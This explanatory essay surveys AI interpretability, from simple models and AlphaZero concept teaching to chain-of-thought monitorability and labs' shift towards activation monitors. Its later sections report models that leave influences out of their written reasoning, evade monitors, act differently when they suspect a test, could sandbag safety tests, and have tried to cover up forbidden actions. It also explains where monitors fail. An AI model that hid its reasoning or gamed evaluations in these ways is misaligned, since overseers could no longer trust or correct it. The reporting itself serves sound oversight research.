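Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who works on interpretable machine learning, argues that people often don't need an opaque model. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she describes a project to help maintain New York City's power grid using messy records, some from the 1880s. An opaque model suggested repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the grid's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the corrected models were more accurate than the opaque ones.

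Rudin argues that many datasets allow a large number of very different models that are about equally accurate. Researchers call these models a *Rashomon set*, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. Suppose that a simple model correctly predicts loan repayment for 80 per cent of 1,000 borrowers, and a more complicated model does so for 81 per cent. Chance alone typically shifts each figure by about 1.3 percentage points, so there is little reason to prefer the complicated model. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models do as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

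This part of the argument doesn't carry over well to language. Text is unpredictable too, but there is so much of it that small differences between models are easy to detect. With a million predictions instead of 1,000, chance would shift those figures by only about 0.04 points. Larger networks also keep getting better at predicting new text, so the data support the extra complexity. No short list of rules predicts text nearly as well as even a modest language model. Rudin's examples are loans, criminal risk and health care, although her lab is also turning to interpretable AI-generated music.

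The idea of a Rashomon set may still apply. Many different networks could predict text equally well, and some could be much more readable than others even if none is simple. Madsen and colleagues use this reasoning to justify fixing their concepts before training. OpenAI's results support the idea, since its sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well but used circuits of very different sizes. But a readable network may take far more computation to find and run than an unreadable one that performs just as well.

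### The price of readability

The opposing view is that a readable network must either predict text less accurately than an ordinary one or use more neurons. If networks use superposition, they probably do so because it helps them predict text. A network of the same size that gives each neuron only one meaning would have to leave some concepts out.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measured this trade-off in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active on any token. A language model given descriptions of the neurons was 86.6 per cent accurate at telling which passages activated them. For an ordinary model that predicts the stories equally well, the figure was 60.5 per cent, and guessing would give 50. But the ordinary model has only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. When the researchers trained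 an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons.

Making the model even sparser, by cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8, required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep performance the same. Korznikov and colleagues think this increase would be practical for large models, because mixture-of-experts models already have many more neurons than they use on any one token, though their own evidence comes only from small models.

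Guide Labs' module adds much less overhead than OpenAI's sparse weights, but it explains much less. It adds 4 per cent to the weights of an 8-billion-weight model and shows which concepts go into the final step. OpenAI's method multiplies the computation by 100 or more and shows the whole route from input to answer, but only for simple tasks in small models. Builders can clearly make some models much more readable by training them differently. Nobody has yet done so for the whole computation of a highly capable model, and if that took anything like as much extra computation as sparse weights do, few companies would pay for it.

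In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a special model a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. The team would like to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in ordinary models.

The researchers have also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a small translator between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

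## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Labels on neurons and libraries of named concepts help only if people have a name for what the network represents. Olah's curve falls a second time, once networks surpass people, because they may not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that outperforms every person must either calculate more than people can or know something they don't.
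2. If its training rewards only results, nothing keeps its concepts close to human ones.
3. People can follow an explanation only if it uses concepts they have.
4. So the more a system's ability depends on concepts people lack, the less of it anyone can explain to them.

The third step is the weakest, because people can learn new concepts. Chess can be used to test whether they can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may stay closer to ours, although later training that rewards only correct results could make them less like ours.

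In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

### Finding something to teach

AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses this to explore how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Both versions came from late in its training, so their disagreements probably involved advanced chess ideas.

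For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step. For example, if the activations were only two numbers, they might be (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) in a rejected one. The direction (1, 0) qualifies because it scores each step by its first number, which gives 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails because it gives 1 against 2 at the first step. The direction (2, 1) also qualifies, but the method favours directions that use fewer of the network's numbers. If the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the comparison.

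A direction found in this way might represent something every player knows, or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore used two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions displaying a concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if the earlier version learned to apply it. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

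The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

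The novelty filter is only an indirect test of what grandmasters know, because it measures what appears in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster could know an idea well but rarely get to use it. Some broader evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't. In the layer the researchers relied on most, AlphaZero's games produced activations in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the positions in its games were no more varied.

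### Four players, 13 puzzles and then 24

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles that displayed the same concepts. The study material did not describe the concepts in words.

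| Player | Before study | After study | Gain in points | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 | 6, then 7 of 16 |

Schut and colleagues report 36 puzzles for each of three players and 48 for the other, but these totals seem to count all three stages, including the one that repeated the first set. The percentages fit tests of 12 or 16 puzzles, so Player 4 solved only one more puzzle after studying than before. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. If the two sets were equally hard, a gain that large would rarely happen by chance.

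The puzzles before and after training may not have been equally hard, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no control group, such as players who studied random positions from its games. The researchers did make this comparison with the student network, which learned much less from random positions, but that doesn't show how people would have done. The grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general preferences. It gives less weight than people do to material (the value of the pieces each side has left) and more to space and active pieces. A player who learned only this could do better on the puzzles for several concepts without having learned any of those concepts.

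An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, which isn't always the move a person should play. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced a draw. One player called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. This counted as a mistake, so their scores may understate what they learned.

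### Learning an idea without a definition

In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king, and in one continuation this makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the player called its move clever and explained that the advanced pawn would also help White's own pawns to attack. On this concept, the player solved none of the four puzzles before studying and two of the four afterwards.

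So this player could give reasons and hadn't just absorbed a habit. But the part the player clearly explained, using a bishop to provoke a weakness, has long been familiar to chess players. Schut and colleagues think the new element may be the queen sacrifice. The player's published comment doesn't mention the sacrifice, so we can't tell from it whether the player understood that part.

The researchers, too, have trouble putting the concepts into words without oversimplifying them, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study. They describe one concept as, roughly, manoeuvres that span the whole board, but nobody could find the move in their example from that description alone. Most players in that position would continue attacking the black king, while AlphaZero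 withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side.

Schut and colleagues say, however, that the concepts often combine known ideas, though in ways that break usual principles such as bringing the king to safety early. Much of what the players had to learn was therefore when a known idea matters. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations. That method could only find concepts people had already named, so it can't show how many others the network contains. But AlphaZero's strength evidently doesn't depend entirely on concepts that are foreign to people.

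Whether the grandmasters understood the concepts depends on what counts as understanding. The puzzle scores measure how well they predict AlphaZero's choices in new positions. That takes more than memory, and it is a real kind of understanding, since skilled people often recognise things they can't define. The evidence would be stronger if the players could also recognise similar-looking positions in which the idea fails, or explain the idea to another grandmaster who then improved without seeing the puzzles, but the study tested neither. Being able to explain the idea matters more for auditing a system than for playing chess, because an auditor has to tell other people what the system will do and why, while a player only has to find the move.

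The players did not learn some of the concepts. One concept put space ahead of material and king safety. A player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before studying it, then missed the move in another puzzle afterwards. Other ideas depend on calculation. In one position, AlphaZero keeps the queens on the board because it has found a precise answer to Black's attack. A grandmaster admired the answer but said it was hard to spot and that keeping the queens would be worrying. A player could understand this plan and still be right to avoid it, because they might not find the answer during a game.

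The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a stronger system has learned. It doesn't show how much they could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that another network could learn from examples. The concepts they discarded weren't necessarily too hard for people, since many may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. The learners were also exceptional players. A concept that a world champion can barely grasp would be of little use to most chess players, and explanations of a chatbot have to make sense to people who aren't experts.

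### Solutions that physicists can't follow

Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because physicists aim to understand everything from first principles. MIT Technology Review published these remarks in November 2026 in an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Newsroom America summarised the excerpt in *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

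Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* (AI designs experiments that no human understands any more) describes what may already be an example, an AI model's improved design for gravitational-wave detectors. According to the article, nobody understands why it works. People can inspect every part of a design and still be unable to explain it, much as they can with a network whose weights are public.

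AI is also improving quickly at theoretical physics. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test of unpublished problems that each take leading physicists about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them. Physicists had already solved these problems, so they are not examples of what Krenn fears, but a system this capable will also work on problems nobody has solved.

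Krenn thinks that tools, possibly based on AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. The chess study gives this idea some support, since people learned things from well-chosen examples that they hadn't learned from AlphaZero's games alone. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the study, has redirected her research towards teaching people at least some of what networks have learned. But Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unsatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

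### Understanding a proof and how a machine found it

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem several times in 2026, when AI systems proved theorems that people had worked on for years. One was a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of bits while looking at the string exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer.

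They reduced this to a question about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits, each of which is 0 or 1:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

A bit's influence is the change in *f* when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.02.

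According to the conjecture, if a polynomial's values stay between 0 and 1 and vary appreciably, at least one bit must have a fair amount of influence, however many bits there are. The amount depends on the polynomial's degree, which is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. If a quantum computer looks at the string *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and continue until the rest hardly matter. For most strings, it therefore never needs exponentially more looks than the quantum computer.

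Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, found the proof with its own research system, running a non-public model from Anthropic. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The proof builds on earlier ideas from several mathematicians. Four experts who had recently settled a special case have since worked through it and written an explanation for others.

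Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted he didn't yet understand the proof, but trusted it because it had been checked in Lean and experts had understood it. So a person can know that a result is correct without knowing why. The experts now know why, but their understanding of the proof doesn't extend to how the system found it. Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed and how much the model did. The proof doesn't show which features or circuits led the model to try one step and abandon another.

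This gap does little harm when the output is a theorem with its proof. We accept proofs from mathematicians without knowing what happened in their brains, because we can check the argument itself. Likewise, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 justified its answer of 95, even though it had added the numbers another way. The gap matters more when the output doesn't give us enough grounds to accept it. A model may give sensible reasons for recommending one job applicant over another even if its choice was decided by the applicant's race. To find out, we would need evidence of how the model reached its recommendation, either from inside the model or from its answers to altered applications.

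Even proofs that Lean has accepted can be hard to understand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. A day later, Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described part of the construction as "alien craziness". Her description resembles the argument from missing concepts, but she also complained of irrelevant citations and terrible writing, and a better exposition might make the ideas look less alien.

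Moshkovitz got some help from Astra, the kind of tool Krenn has in mind. When she asked what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, Astra assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Lean can check such an answer if someone writes it out formally, but no comparable program can check a model's explanation of why it or another model made a particular decision.

People may run out of time to study AI systems' results before they reach concepts they can't understand. In November, Aaronson wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest all the new solutions. Even if experts can understand every proof given a few weeks, they will fall further behind if AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them.

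## How much reasoning models leave unwritten

Most leading models now write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is the most accessible evidence of how a model reached an answer, because people can read it without the model's weights or training in interpretability. An auditor who suspects that a model turned down a job applicant because of race can search the reasoning for a mention of race. The chain of thought is also better evidence than an explanation the user asks for afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to produce that answer.

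For some problems, a model has to write out part of its reasoning. A network can do only so many steps in succession before it produces a token, because each step takes at least one layer. If a calculation takes 200 steps and each depends on the one before, a model with 80 layers, like Chinchilla, can't finish it in one pass. It has to write at least two intermediate results, which then go back in at the first layer. It doesn't have to write them in plain English, but models learn to reason largely from human writing, and so far they mostly use plain English.

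A model doesn't have to write down reasoning that it can do in one pass. Developers also mostly reward models for right answers, which doesn't guarantee that the text reports what the answer depended on. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each written step affects the answer. On school mathematics problems, anything the models wrote after the fifth of six steps read like reasoning but made almost no difference to the answer or made it worse. On one set of logic puzzles, the later steps interfered with a correct answer that the model Gemma had already computed.

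### Hints the models left out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models write down something that has been shown to influence them. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were remarks that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, while others put the answer in data attached to the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model had acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

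Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. Claude wrote more on average when it left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded right answers raised the rate of mentions at first, but it then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set.

The test is severe because a model can easily follow a hint in one pass, with hardly any computation. The low rates are a good reason not to treat a motive's absence from the text as evidence that the model didn't have it. They are much weaker evidence about long calculations, where the model needs the text.

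In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The researchers called readable reasoning a unique but fragile opportunity for safety, and admitted that monitoring it "is imperfect and allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed". The paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), and the European Union's code of practice has since turned this into a report filed with the EU's AI Office.

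### Forty minutes of mathematics in one pass

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In a May 2026 report, introduced by *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI concluded that existing oversight largely worked but could erode.

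Seven months later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties oversight relies on were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), added that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

The clearest result comes from testing models on mathematics competition problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model only solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can also dodge monitoring?", 2026).

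The 40 minutes measure the difficulty of the problems. Astra itself answers at once. Each problem has an estimated time for a strong student, and the researchers look for the time at which the model gets half the problems right. A common way to do this is to fit a curve such as

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the student's time for a problem, *h* is the model's *time horizon*, and *k* determines how quickly the model's success falls as problems get longer. Suppose *h* is 40 minutes and *k* is 1.5. The model would then solve 89 per cent of 10-minute problems, 50 per cent of 40-minute problems and 11 per cent of 160-minute problems. So a horizon of 40 minutes doesn't mean that the model can do everything a student does in that time, even in mathematics.

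AISI's earlier estimate, made in September, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. AISI warned then that Astra's figure might be too high if its training data had included some of the problems, since a model can recall an answer without working it out.

A separate estimate makes it unlikely that recall explains most of the jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of them. It improved a lot on tasks that require several steps in succession, such as following a chain of references, and remembering published competition problems would not help much with those. Using data up to April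 2026, the same group had forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### What the written reasoning still reveals

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, so OpenAI also measured what Astra's written reasoning reveals in ordinary use. In these tests, another model, the monitor, tries to answer a question about how Astra handled a task. For instance, the researchers add something to a prompt that shifts Astra's answers, and the monitor has to judge whether the addition influenced a particular answer. Depending on the test, the monitor sees only the written reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything.

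The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that raises the alarm every time scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it never clears a harmless case.

Monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of text, whether they read only the reasoning or saw everything. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to Astra writing less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and is more often empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, most of the difference disappeared.

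In one test, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Much the same failure appeared in the hint study of 2025. Oddly, Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, and monitors that saw only actions and outputs generally did better on Astra than on Sol. People would therefore learn less about Astra's behavior from its reasoning alone than they would have about Sol's, but slightly more from its answers alone.

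Astra also has more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain words or using only small letters. Asked to alternate capitals and small letters throughout, Astra solved a physics problem that way. Told to think about anything but the question, it described sunlight falling on a wooden desk and still named the right official. (That question needed only memory, so the example demonstrates control over the text more than hidden calculation.)

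| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written working (AISI, September) | | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | | 48% | 93% |

Control matters because a model that can shape its reasoning when asked might also do so unasked. AISI tested only what models do when instructed, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI's report has no figures on how often models shape their reasoning in real use. AISI also found that Astra writes in a compressed style that people can generally follow, though more of its phrases have no clear meaning. Preliminary evidence from AISI suggests that the reasoning gets harder to read later in a long task.

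OpenAI released Astra anyway because it broke rules less often than Sol in tests. In one test, a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, the company's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the chain of thought. Astra's reasoning contains less evidence, so part of the difference could be misbehaviour that it didn't write down. Astra also did better in several tests that were scored on what the models did.

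### The same trend at other companies

The problem may not be limited to one company's model. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and in AISI's adversarial tests, recent models evaded monitors more often than older ones.

In 96 per cent of runs in a test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic had itself found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and said that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

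Researchers know about the suspicion because Mythos 5.2 wrote it down, so this doesn't show that the model leaves more of its reasoning unwritten. If a model took the possibility into account within a single pass, researchers would have nothing to count, and the model's good behaviour in tests would look more reassuring than it should.

### Capability, training or architecture

These tests cover the leading models, unlike the studies of circuits and neurons, and they measure successive models from the same company. They are the most direct evidence that models can become harder to understand as they become more capable. They don't show that greater capability is the cause, because Astra also differs from Sol in its training and perhaps in its design.

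OpenAI has compared versions of Astra from different points in its training, which outsiders can't do. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This control grew more than it had in earlier models. Astra's ability to act or answer without writing out any reasoning grew along with it, which supports the view that both come from the same gain in ability. But a correlation within one model is weak evidence, and OpenAI says it is still investigating the causes.

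Training could also have caused the change more directly. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to produce it whether or not the answer depends on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore warns that training on the written reasoning may make it less useful for monitoring, even though rewarding sound steps could improve safety in other ways. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the company said it did not intend Astra to write less. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can also change the reasoning.

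OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's greater control over its text doesn't come from a change in architecture. That assurance doesn't cover the longer time horizon, which could also depend on architecture. For instance, a network with more layers can do more steps before it has to write.

A more drastic design change would remove the need to write. In an ordinary transformer, only the chosen token goes back to the first layer. With *opaque recurrence*, the network also feeds back its internal lists of numbers, so the limit set by the number of layers no longer applies, and the model could finish the 200-step calculation without writing anything. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety group, warns that such designs could rapidly make reasoning much harder to monitor, as could agents that exchange internal numbers instead of text. It wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification,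 how far their designs allow either. At present, the public has to rely on the companies' own statements.

So the most likely explanation for Astra is one kind of capability, the ability to do more before it writes anything. When developers first taught models to reason at length, the models instead became more capable by writing more, which gave readers more to examine. Two models could get the same benchmark score, one with pages of working and the other with none, and the score wouldn't show which one an auditor could follow.

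### Whether developers could reverse it

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and performs about as well, though this takes more computing power.

For example, a model with 32 billion weights might solve a task after writing 500 tokens, while one with 8 billion weights needs 4,000. At two operations per weight per token, the large model uses 32 trillion operations and the small one 64 trillion. The developer pays for twice the computation and the user waits for eight times as many tokens, but a monitor has eight times as much text to read. In the study, asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning behind its replies also improved monitoring.

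These measures change how much a model writes but leave it able to reason without writing. A model that writes at length because training rewards it may also be padding. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, which keeps users from using the most opaque setting, but Astra sometimes writes almost nothing even with reasoning on.

OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can undo the increase in control in future models, and whether training can encourage informative reasoning without teaching models to disguise it. It admits "real uncertainty" about whether this will work. It says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it doesn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The Next Web reports that Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. A company that pays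 for longer reasoning while its competitors don't will have a slower and more expensive product.

### What still works

凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. Models have difficulty following instructions about their reasoning once it runs to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated text. A plan too complicated to work out in one pass through the model should therefore still leave traces in the written reasoning, and highly destructive actions are usually easy to notice even when there is no reasoning to read.

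Misbehaviour is hard to detect when the action itself looks innocent. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test. Nobody could tell from its answers alone whether it was failing on purpose or lacked the ability, and getting a question wrong on purpose doesn't take 200 steps. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and expects that monitors reading only actions or written reasoning may reliably detect fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future.

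Users see even less of a model's reasoning than monitors do. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what companies let outsiders see, found in May 2026 that OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning and a token count, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but leaves both out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks through the service that customers use, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries never arrived.

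An outside auditor who has only these summaries can't repeat most of OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI can read the raw text, but that text now reveals less, so the company is also investigating monitors that use the model's activations.

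## Why two laboratories moved away from complete explanation

Building monitors that read activations is a more modest goal than the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind once had. Both teams wanted to take whole models apart and explain how the parts produce behaviour. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that this was no longer its main goal, and Anthropic's team did the same a year later. The change could mean that full understanding is out of reach, at least for now, or that people can learn what they need to know about a model without fully understanding it.

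### The 2027 target

Amodei's 2025 essay was the most prominent statement of the older ambition. He wrote that the field had spent years trying to build something like a highly accurate MRI scanner that would fully reveal how a model works, and that recent breakthroughs had given it a real chance of success. Developers would scan a model for problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, then retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor does with a patient under treatment. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

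Amodei chose the date because he thought AI might advance faster than interpretability. He expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He found encouragement in an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools.

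Detecting most problems in a model requires less than explaining everything about it, just as a doctor can find a tumour without understanding the whole body. But Amodei expected to detect problems by mapping features and circuits, and that map was far from finished. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, many times the number Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A laboratory could therefore give up on the map and still try to detect most problems by other means.

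### What DeepMind changed

Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues explained DeepMind's decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed with the progress of reverse engineering, including their own. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. The obstacles included overlapping features, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders, and components that compensate when a researcher switches off another. An agent's behaviour also depends on which tokens the program happens to pick and on what its tools return, so even a complete account of one pass through the network would leave a lot unexplained.

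Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

The DeepMind researchers also had a more hopeful reason, which was that partial understanding can be useful. Their example was Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour in those tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team computed the direction in the model's activations that separates a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The team had a very incomplete understanding of how Sonnet recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders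 worked no better than this simple method.

The DeepMind researchers point out that it is hard to tell whether such a subtraction reveals what the model would do outside a test or causes the misbehaviour as a side effect. One check is to subtract a random direction of the same length. If misbehaviour rose just as much, the subtraction would probably be causing it by damaging the model.

DeepMind now measures success by *proxy tasks*, which have measurable results on today's models and stand in for goals that concern future ones. Examples include finding a hidden aim that other researchers have trained into a model and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Its researchers start with the simplest methods, such as reading the chain of thought, and try complicated ones only if those fail. They can also explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to do this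 for no more than two weeks before looking for a proxy task to check the findings.

The team thinks it would have progressed faster in 2024 if it had judged sparse autoencoders this way instead of by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Proxy tasks can also mislead. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception completely.

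### Anthropic's reasons

In the note of 3 December 2026, Lindsey prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mostly for practical reasons. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other models have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such an incident want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in the situation influenced it, and the model's outputs may not show either.

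Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors built on these translation tools in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

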